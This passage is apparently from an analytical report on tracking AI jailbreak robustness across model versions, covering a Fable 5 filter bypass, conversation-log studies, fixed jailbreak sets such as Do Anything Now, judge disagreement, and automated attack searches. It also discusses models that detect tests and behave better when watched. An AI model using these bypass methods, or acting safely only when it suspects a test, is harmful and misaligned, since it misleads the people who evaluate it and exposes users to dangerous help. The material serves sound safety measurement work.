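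Other accounts differ on how accidental this was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

On Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Late that afternoon the Commerce Department sent a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the script got its last reply just before 10 p.m. Eastern time.

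Neither Amazon nor the government published the report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked it to do that instead. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

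Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully prevent it and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. According to CyberScoop, dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris said they hadn't read the report.

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it intended Fable 5's filters to block.

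Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. The results come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, but the government or Amazon could easily refute them if they were false.

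David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the public model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks said a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

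Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised it in their discussions of the jailbreak. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau that administers export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

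The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was talking about what had got through its filters, which was minor, while officials were more concerned about what the model could do without them. One official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as comparable threats because none was as capable as Mythos. On that view, even a small gap in the safeguards is alarming because someone might be able to widen it. This worry is reasonable, but the Amazon report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, contains no evidence that anyone had done so.

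Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

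The new filter suggests that Anthropic can block the behaviour, which Moussouris had said it couldn't do. Moussouris seems to have been right about the drawback, though, because Anthropic itself says the filter more often interrupts people doing ordinary coding and debugging.

Checks supported Amazon's finding that a reworded request could get Fable 5 to do something its filters had been set to block. The published evidence did not support the much larger claim that this had unlocked Mythos's special abilities. Neither result shows much about how hard a serious attack would be, which later and more systematic tests of Fable 5 addressed.

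Even professionals were wrong at first about the cause of the suspension. Four days after it, 0DIN blamed Pliny's post, which contradicts the accounts from Anthropic, Sacks and the reporters who traced the decision to Amazon. It was a natural guess because the post was the most visible jailbreak of the week.

### Noticing a change and explaining it

In the cases of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, users who reported a change were right. They were much less accurate about what had changed, and they had little chance of judging the size of the change because users' experiences could vary so much. No one could have told from the replies how long a problem would last, either. The sycophantic GPT-4o was gone within days, while the misrouting of Claude requests went on for about a month. Someone who compared two models during one of those periods might have formed a lasting opinion based on a temporary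 fault.

Fable 5 fits this pattern poorly because Pliny and Amazon's researchers reported getting past a new model's safeguards, not a change in a model. As in the other cases, the initial report was a bad guide to how much the finding mattered, and judging its importance took access to the model, the transcripts and several other models for comparison. The hypothesis that users are good at detecting change therefore rests on three cases, each involving a change within a single named model rather than a comparison between generations.

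We also can't tell from those three cases how often such complaints are right. They are well known because an investigation found something. If users complain for weeks about a model that hasn't changed, the developer has little reason to publish a postmortem, and few people would remember it if it did. Three justified waves of complaints out of four in these years would mean users were right 75% of the time, while three out of 50 would mean they were right 6% of the time. Nobody has counted the waves or knows how many real changes passed without complaint.

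Welinder's explanation for the GPT-4 complaints is a reason to expect a fair number of false alarms. People who use a model every day keep discovering its faults, so it can seem to decline even if it hasn't changed. Users haven't yet found the faults in a new version, which could easily make it look better than the old one for its first few weeks.

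## What large logs of user conversations show

People who post screenshots of jailbreaks leave out their failed attempts. A log of everything users typed into a chatbot includes the failures, so researchers can work out what share of attempts succeeded. The best-known public log is WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses.

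### A study of two million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined WildChat with five other collections, for a total of 2,224,629 conversations. Two of those five came from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

There were too many conversations to read, so the researchers used software that scores text for toxicity, roughly how abusive, obscene, sexual or threatening its wording is. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5 out of 1, and as a successful one if the model's text did too. By this rule, 36,288 attempts succeeded and 73,941 failed, a success rate of about a third.

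They then measured how complex the users' messages were in a sample of 103,981 conversations, using properties such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts were about as complex as normal conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be more complex.

To compare groups, Creo and colleagues used Cliff's delta. Take one value at random from group X and one from group Y. Delta is the probability that the first is larger minus the probability that it is smaller:

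δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

The delta statistic runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither of the two groups being compared tends to have higher values. The largest difference in complexity was in length, with a delta of 0.20, so a random successful jailbreak was longer than a random normal conversation about 60% of the time. The researchers treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range.

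Creo and colleagues conclude that human attackers have reached a practical ceiling, so defenders are not in an endless arms race. This is a lot to infer from the style of people's prompts. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks that were circulating online, which takes no sophistication. The models of 2023 were also easy to break, so attackers had little reason to try anything elaborate. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might develop more complex attacks, which ordinary users could then copy.

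### The drop in June 2023

The paper also claims that "Assistants are becoming safer over time". The evidence comes only from WildChat, because no other collection had dated conversations over a long enough period. In June 2023 the toxicity of the models' replies fell, with a delta of −0.217, which means that a random reply from after the drop was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. In the other months delta stayed within 0.052 of zero, except in the last month, when toxicity rose with a delta of 0.125, which the researchers consider too small to matter.

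The logs show a single improvement followed by months of little change, so it would be a mistake to predict further improvement from them. Delta measures how consistently scores changed, not how much. If every reply's toxicity score fell from 0.02 to 0.01, delta would be −1, its most extreme value, even though all the replies were harmless to begin with.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier described the same drop. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' messages. After June, the chatbot's rate fell sharply below the users' rate, and Zhao and colleagues report that it kept falling. Creo and colleagues found almost no change in those later months. The two teams may disagree because they measured toxicity differently. Zhao and colleagues counted messages that either of two detectors flagged, with a lower threshold for one of them.

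Both teams attribute the drop to an OpenAI update. Tech.co reported that applications using the standard versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would switch to new releases automatically on 27 June. The explanation is plausible, but the new releases were in use for only the last four days of June, so it fits a fall between June and July much better than one between May and June. Zhao and colleagues also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money, which changed the mix of models, and perhaps of users, at almost the same time.

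Even if the update caused the drop, it did little to stop jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues' forum prompts worked almost as well on the June release of GPT-3.5 as on the March release. The large improvement came only with the November release, which WildChat never used.

### Toxic wording and dangerous help

Toxicity is a poor measure of danger. Creo and colleagues' rule counts an explicit sex scene as a successful jailbreak if the user requested it in explicit terms, but it counts calm, accurate instructions for poisoning a reservoir as a normal conversation if the user asked politely. The first kind of case dominates the data, since OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual.

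The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' figures for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat. They counted a use as successful if either detector flagged the reply:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.9% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.8% |
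| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.4% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.2% |

Do Anything Now was the most widely used of these prompts and had by far the lowest success rate. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist it. But it is a general-purpose jailbreak, while several of the others are designed to produce erotica, which the detectors flag whenever the prompt works. If someone used Do Anything Now to get a polite explanation of how to pick a lock, that would count as a failure in the table. The figures also combine data from 13 months and several model releases, so they can't show whether any of the prompts stopped working.

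Detectors often disagree about what is toxic. In WildChat, one flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two detectors on 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had shared publicly. One detector flagged Claude's replies most often (6.4%, against 3.7% for Grok), while the other flagged Grok's most often (6.3%, against 3.1% for Claude). Only 946 of the conversations were with Claude, so its figures are also less certain. ShareChat has a more basic weakness as evidence about failed attempts, because users chose which conversations to share.

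### Newer logs that compare versions

Two studies from 2026 compare successive versions of ChatGPT in real use. Both assess what the replies say, not just how toxic the wording is, but neither measures how often jailbreaks succeed.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories. The researchers found 15,555 conversations about health and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the safety of the replies from 1 to 7. They classed a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. One such reply advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. Toxicity detectors aren't designed to flag such advice.

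The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It rose from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. GPT-5.2 had lower rates, but they are based on at most 282 conversations per country. The increase also appeared among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health. Among these people, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

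This doesn't prove that the newer models gave worse advice, because people may have asked them harder questions, and a longer conversation has more chances to include a bad reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep users talking for longer. They claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, but that still counts against the idea that each version is safer in every respect.

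OpenAI has much more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They used GPT-5 to detect replies that broke OpenAI's content rules. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Type of reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
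|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, hateful replies more than tripled, while help with wrongdoing fell by more than half. Whether ChatGPT seems to have become safer therefore depends on which of these a forecaster tracks. Help with wrongdoing matters more for most forecasts about misuse.

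The rates also depend on what users ask for. When fewer people ask for help with a crime, the rate falls even if the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

To separate the model's effects from those of its users, the researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 content categories whose rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But when the researchers predicted actual rates for GPT-5.4 across all 20 types of misbehaviour they tracked,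 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

This method is a promising way to compare versions because both models face the same conversations. It helps little in forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet, since someone has to run the new model. Outsiders can try the method with public logs, though less accurately. Using 100,000 WildChat conversations, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

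WildChat now runs to July 2025, but the newer data are hard to use for tracking trends. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that 39% of the expanded collection consisted of conversations built from repeated templates, many of them apparently sent by automated programs. These conversations increased so sharply after September 2024 that Hicke and Tomlinson left the later data out of their main analysis. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the standard public version also omits 1.54 million toxic conversations. A researcher studying jailbreaks would need the restricted version that includes them.

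### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Logs are good evidence about what happens to ordinary users, such as how often they get hateful replies or bad medical advice. They also average out some of the luck that makes a single test unreliable. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found many cases in WildChat and another log in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. A user who saw only one of those replies could easily misjudge how strict the model was.

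Large logs of user conversations are much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, partly because many users leave when a model refuses. Kireyev estimates that a refusal from the original GPT-4 made users 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, although about half of the models with precise estimates showed no clear effect. When a user gives up after one refusal, the log records a failed attempt but can't show whether a tenth would have worked.

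An average success rate also doesn't show how effective the best attack is. If a million people try to break a model and only one succeeds, the average is very low, but the safeguards still have a serious weakness if that person has found a universal jailbreak.

The most dangerous attackers may not appear in the logs. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, traffic from outside applications, and conversations from people who had opted out of having their data used for training. A careful attacker would have good reason to choose any of these options. The researchers also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of one million.

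## Fixed attack sets run on successive versions

Logs of ordinary conversations include few attempts by determined attackers. To test models against such attempts, researchers can save prompts that skilled attackers have written and send them unchanged to each new model. A prompt reused this way is called a static attack.

In a typical study, researchers send the same set of static attacks to an old model and its successor. A person or another model judges which replies give harmful help. The researchers then compare the two models' attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attempts that produce such help.

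This design solves several problems with hobbyists' reports. The researchers record failed attacks as well as successful ones, and they test both models on the same prompts, so neither gets an easier test or a less patient tester.

The main weakness of fixed attack sets is that real attackers use adaptive attacks, revising an attack in response to what the target model does. An old attack that still works on a new model is strong evidence of a vulnerability, since anyone can copy and paste it, but one that fails is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a small change may make it work again. For example, small changes to Shen and colleagues' forum prompts restored about half of their lost effectiveness.

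### Eight models and 726 prompts

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* provides the most direct evidence from a fixed set that a new version does not always resist attacks better than the last. Researchers at Appen, a data-labelling company, had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activities, unethical behaviour or disinformation. Half the prompts use only text, and the other half make the same requests with the help of an image, for example by putting the harmful words inside it.

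The researchers sent every prompt to four models, and later to a newer model from each of the same developers. People who didn't know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings.

In the table below, the ASR column gives the published rates. The other columns are shares of all ratings, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

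| Older and newer model | ASR | Moderately harmful or worse | Extremely harmful | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 15.2%, 12.7% | 5.2%, 1.4% | 62.8%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 5.7%, 8.2% | 1.8%, 1.5% | 12.9%, 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 53.4%, 43.4% | 22.5%, 13.6% | 2.1%, 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 30.9%, 26.9% | 12.7%, 8.7% | 31.1%, 40.0% |

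The published rates rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. These rates closely match the share of ratings above the lowest grade, so they seem to include replies that raters called "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having "minor, negligible impact". All of GPT's increase came from that grade. Counting only replies rated moderately harmful or worse, GPT-5 had a lower rate than GPT-4o, while the newer Claude still had a higher rate than the older one. "Extremely harmful" ratings became less common in all four families.

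The change in refusals probably explains much of this. Raters marked the answer as a flat refusal in 63% of their ratings of GPT-4o, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. This fits OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 to give the most helpful safe answer instead of refusing. A flat refusal can hardly be even mildly harmful, so a model that engages with more prompts has more chances to be rated mildly harmful.

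It would also explain why GPT's rate rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text prompts. In the study's statistical model, GPT-4o had an estimated 83% chance of flatly refusing a prompt with an image and a 40% chance of flatly refusing a text prompt.

The paper's main text gives GPT-4o's success rate on text prompts as 0.043 and GPT-5's as 0.262, a sixfold rise, but it also reports a fall of 4 percentage points. The 0.043 is almost certainly a mistake, because the appendix and an earlier report on the first four models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), both give GPT-4o's rate as 0.30, which fits the fall. Several other odd figures in the same passage match probabilities from the earlier report's statistical model, so the researchers may have mixed up two kinds of result.

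The paper also says Claude had low harm scores because it had the highest refusal rates in both rounds. But by the paper's own counts, GPT-4o flatly refused about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The change of raters is a more serious problem for the comparison. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, apparently with no overlap. If the second group was quicker to call a reply mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse even if their replies were just as safe. "Mildly harmful" ratings became more common in three of the four families. The statistical analysis adjusts for differences between individual raters, but it can't reliably distinguish a stricter group from a more harmful set of models when nobody rated both. The researchers could have checked whether the second group was stricter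 by asking it to rate some of the older replies.

Pixtral Large is also much bigger than Pixtral 12B, so they differ in size as well as age. The study is good evidence that newer models refuse less bluntly and some evidence that Claude became easier to attack with these prompts, but poor evidence that GPT-5 gives more dangerous help than GPT-4o.

### Studies that found improvement

Two other studies from 2026 found that newer models resist known attacks better. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 malicious questions and combined each with 11 jailbreak methods, for a total of 660 attacks. They used these methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, and the trend was especially clear within each family.

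An attack counted as successful only if the reply addressed the malicious request and answered it completely. Small models sometimes did better than large ones under this rule because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in a jailbreak. A low success rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability. This makes the lower success rates of newer models more impressive, since those models are usually better at following instructions.

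Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, tested 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark from early 2024. Many of the methods adapt to the target, so the study held the requests and methods fixed but not the exact prompts. These are average success rates across the 13 methods for six of the models, including results on a second set of requests that the researchers wrote later:

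| Model | Year | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 62% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 62% | 61% |

Xu and colleagues describe a "qualitative leap" in robustness and name o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the leaders. Their text gives an average of about 17% for each model, but their table gives 23% for Claude. They suggest that the gains came from training models to reason about safety rules before answering, along with more red teaming and several layers of safeguards, but they didn't test these explanations.

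OpenAI's o1-mini was much harder to break than GPT-3.5, but this improvement was not a general trend. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were about as easy to break as GPT-3.5, and Qwen3-235B was much easier to break than Qwen2.5-Max, an earlier model from the same developer, Alibaba. The survey tested only one Claude model, so it can't show whether Claude was improving.

Averages also hide large differences between attacks. The LLM-Adaptive attack worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and never on o1-mini. ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task, worked 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and still 68.5% of the time on o1-mini. Someone who tested only with LLM-Adaptive would think OpenAI had solved the problem, even though results from ReNeLLM would suggest only modest progress. Attackers can choose whichever method works best, so the highest success rate is often more useful than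 the average. The highest rate fell from 95% on GPT-3.5 to 68.5% on o1-mini, while the average fell from 59% to 17%.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can train a new model on the requests in a public benchmark such as HarmBench. A model trained this way will score better on that benchmark even if attackers who make other requests succeed as often as before.

Xu and colleagues tested for this in two ways, and their results suggest that it matters more than they conclude. First, they wrote new requests that had little overlap with HarmBench. The newer models they considered most robust still did much better than the older ones, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and o1-mini shrank from 42 percentage points to about 20.

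On Qwen2.5-Max, LLM-Adaptive never worked with HarmBench's requests but worked 74% of the time with the new ones. ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 0% to 66%. Most likely, the model or its filters had learned to recognise HarmBench's requests, though a fault in the testing could have produced the same pattern.

For the second test, the researchers trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. The average success rate of attacks on HarmBench requests fell from about 60% to 32%. Attacks on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 20% of the time, so training on the benchmark alone closed roughly 70% of the gap between the older models and these two.

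The trained models improved almost as much on the new requests, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of questions to refuse. But the new requests used the same 13 attack methods, so neither test can show how much of the newer models' advantage came from training against those methods, or how well the models would resist an unpublished one.

The JailMeter results may exaggerate progress for a different reason. Newer models could look more robust merely because they differ from the models used to develop the attacks. Where a method needed a model to develop its prompts, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, and they apparently sent the finished prompts unchanged to all 12 models. Attacks tuned to one model often work less well on others. In the study of Google's Gemma models, even when a model didn't refuse an attack from another generation, most of the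 replies were not harmful.

These objections apply less to the Appen prompts. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month before Van Doren and Ford published their report, so the company had little opportunity to train the model on the published examples. This is one advantage of private prompts, although a developer can still collect them when researchers send them to its models.

### An old jailbreak that still worked

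Developers don't always fix known attacks. In May 2026 FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, in which Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Across the tests, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

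A static attack is very informative in this case. DeepSeek had released a new version without fixing a public weakness in the old one, and finding this out didn't require a skilled or persistent tester, or a guess about whether a better attack existed.

Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, an earlier model, and all of them worked. The two tests used different prompts, so they can't show whether V4-Pro was slightly better or worse than R1. But attacks succeeded nearly every time on both models, which leaves little room for a meaningful improvement between them.

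A forecast based on OpenAI's models would have been badly wrong about DeepSeek's. Known attacks become less effective when a developer works to stop them, and some developers evidently put much less work into this than others.

### Changing the judge

Two studies that use the same prompts can report very different success rates if they use different judges. Huang and colleagues measured this on 330 replies from GPT-4o-mini, after removing obvious refusals. Human judges found that 73 of the replies (22%) fully answered the malicious request.

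The researchers then tried judging methods from earlier studies. JailbreakRadar found 72 of the 73 successes but also flagged 233 other replies, which would have given a success rate of 92%. StrongREJECT flagged about 8% of the replies it judged and missed roughly three-quarters of the real successes. Both used the same model as a judge, with different instructions. Someone who switched from JailbreakRadar to StrongREJECT between versions could report a large improvement even if the tested models' replies had not changed.

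Upgrading the judge model can also change the result. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the more capable GPT-5.1 as the judge, StrongREJECT failed to identify any of the successful jailbreaks. They think its strict criteria became even stricter when a more capable model applied them. A StrongREJECT score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the responses. OpenAI had cited StrongREJECT in defence of GPT-5's safety, but its set-up may have been different, so this finding doesn't show that its results were wrong.

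The judge that Huang and colleagues built agreed with people on 97% of the replies, and the smaller version they used to compare models agreed on 95%. But they trained the smaller version on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, so it may be less accurate on newer models, which often mix partial help with safety advice.

A study that compares versions should therefore save the old replies and have the same judge score the old and new ones. Human raters cost more than a model judge, but having them rescore even a few hundred old replies would show whether a new group of raters was stricter than the previous one.

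### Tests that have become too easy

Old attack sets eventually stop distinguishing between good models. The cloud company Ubicloud tested Claude and three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three of the four refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench's prompts, and those three also resisted every saved attack Ubicloud used from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Ubicloud noted that a buyer who looked only at well-known tests would think the leading open-weight models were about as safe as Claude.

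When a model already refuses 99% of the prompts in a fixed set, its successor's score can rise by at most one percentage point, however much better its safeguards are. The successor could also become more vulnerable to newer attacks without its score falling. Recent models still differ greatly under harder tests. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks.

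The obvious solution is a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with those from the old test. Suppose a developer's old model refused 98% of the prompts in an easy test, and its new model refuses 85% in a harder one. We can't tell from those figures which model is more robust. The developer has to run the old model on the new test as well, and outsiders can do this only while the old model is still available.

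### Developers' own comparisons

Developers are well placed to make these comparisons because they keep their old models and can test them with and without filters. They also choose which tests and earlier models to include in their reports.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares Opus 4 with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads). These are the shares of attacks that failed:

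| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |

The newer model did slightly worse without the safeguards and slightly better with them, but both differences are too small to establish a trend. The safeguards had a far larger effect than the change in version, cutting successful attacks on Opus 4 from 29% to 11%. A forecaster who looked only at the protected systems could easily attribute the safeguards' effect to the model.

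The choice of earlier model can also change how much improvement a comparison seems to show. Suppose a new model breaks a rule in 4% of test runs, while one of the developer's older models did so in 40% and another in 5%. The new model breaks the rule a tenth as often as the first older model, but almost as often as the second.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested.

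If models behave better when they detect a test, and newer models detect tests more often, scores can improve without any improvement in real use. Suppose two versions both break the rules in 2% of runs when they detect a test and 40% when they don't. The older version detects the test in 10% of runs, so its measured rate is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 40% = 36.2%

The newer version detects it in 95% of runs, so its rate is

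0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

The measured rate falls by almost 90%, although both versions would behave equally badly in a situation that didn't look like a test.

Researchers can count how often a model remarks on being tested. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, so a low count doesn't mean it rarely detects tests.

Test detection is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak studies. A model that refuses a prompt because it looks like a well-known jailbreak should also refuse when a real attacker sends the same prompt. The refusal is misleading only if the model recognized the test from something else, such as a fake company with implausible files or a question that appears word for word in a public benchmark. Researchers can reduce this risk by using material from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did when they had new models continue old ChatGPT exchanges.

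## Attacks searched for afresh on each version

Suppose the newspaper retrains its crossword bot to refuse stories about puzzle-solving grandmothers. A tester resends the old request, gets a refusal and records an improvement. But the retraining may also have made the bot give every answer to anyone who claims to be proofreading the page. The tester won't find this by resending the old request, because it only checks for the old weakness.

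A comparison is fairer if the attacker has the same time and tools on each version and can look for whatever works there. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on one model and sent to another. They argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if both measure the same kind of thing. Hobbyists' comparisons often fail this condition because a jailbreak saved from the old model was a direct attack there but is a transfer attack on the new one.

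### How an automated search works

A person can search by hand, but software can make thousands of attempts and put the same effort into each model. Methods differ in detail, but most of them repeat a simple loop:

1. The software proposes some attacks, either by recombining known tricks or by having an attacking model write them.
2. It sends them to the target, and a judge scores how much harmful help each reply gives.
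3. It keeps the attacks with the best scores.
4. It varies those attacks and goes back to step 2, until it runs out of time or money.

A search on the crossword bot might start with ten requests, of which nine fail and one, a claim to work for the newspaper, gets the first letter of an answer. The next round would try claims to be ten kinds of newspaper employee, and claiming to be the proofreader might get the whole grid.

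The number of tries per request has to match across versions, because researchers use "attack success rate" for results from one try and from many. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, trying each of 100 requests once will succeed on about 5 of them, while trying each one 20 times will succeed on about 64.

When a search finds no successful attack, a better attacking model or a larger budget might still have found one. These studies are therefore more useful for comparing versions than for showing that any one version is secure.

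### Four generations of Gemma

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) reports a search of this kind on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The November 2026 revision, retitled *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, corrected an important mistake in the first version's method of counting successes.

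The search started from HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. It sorted attacks into a grid by the trick they used (such as role-play), any encoding that disguised the text, and the subject of the request. Each of the 288 cells held only the best-scoring attack of its type, which kept the search from producing too many variants of one trick. Each run made about 10,000 attempts, in 200 rounds of 50, and Mitra did three runs on each model.

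In the first two rows below, a reply counts as a success only if the judge found harmful content in it. The last row comes from the first version of the paper, which counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
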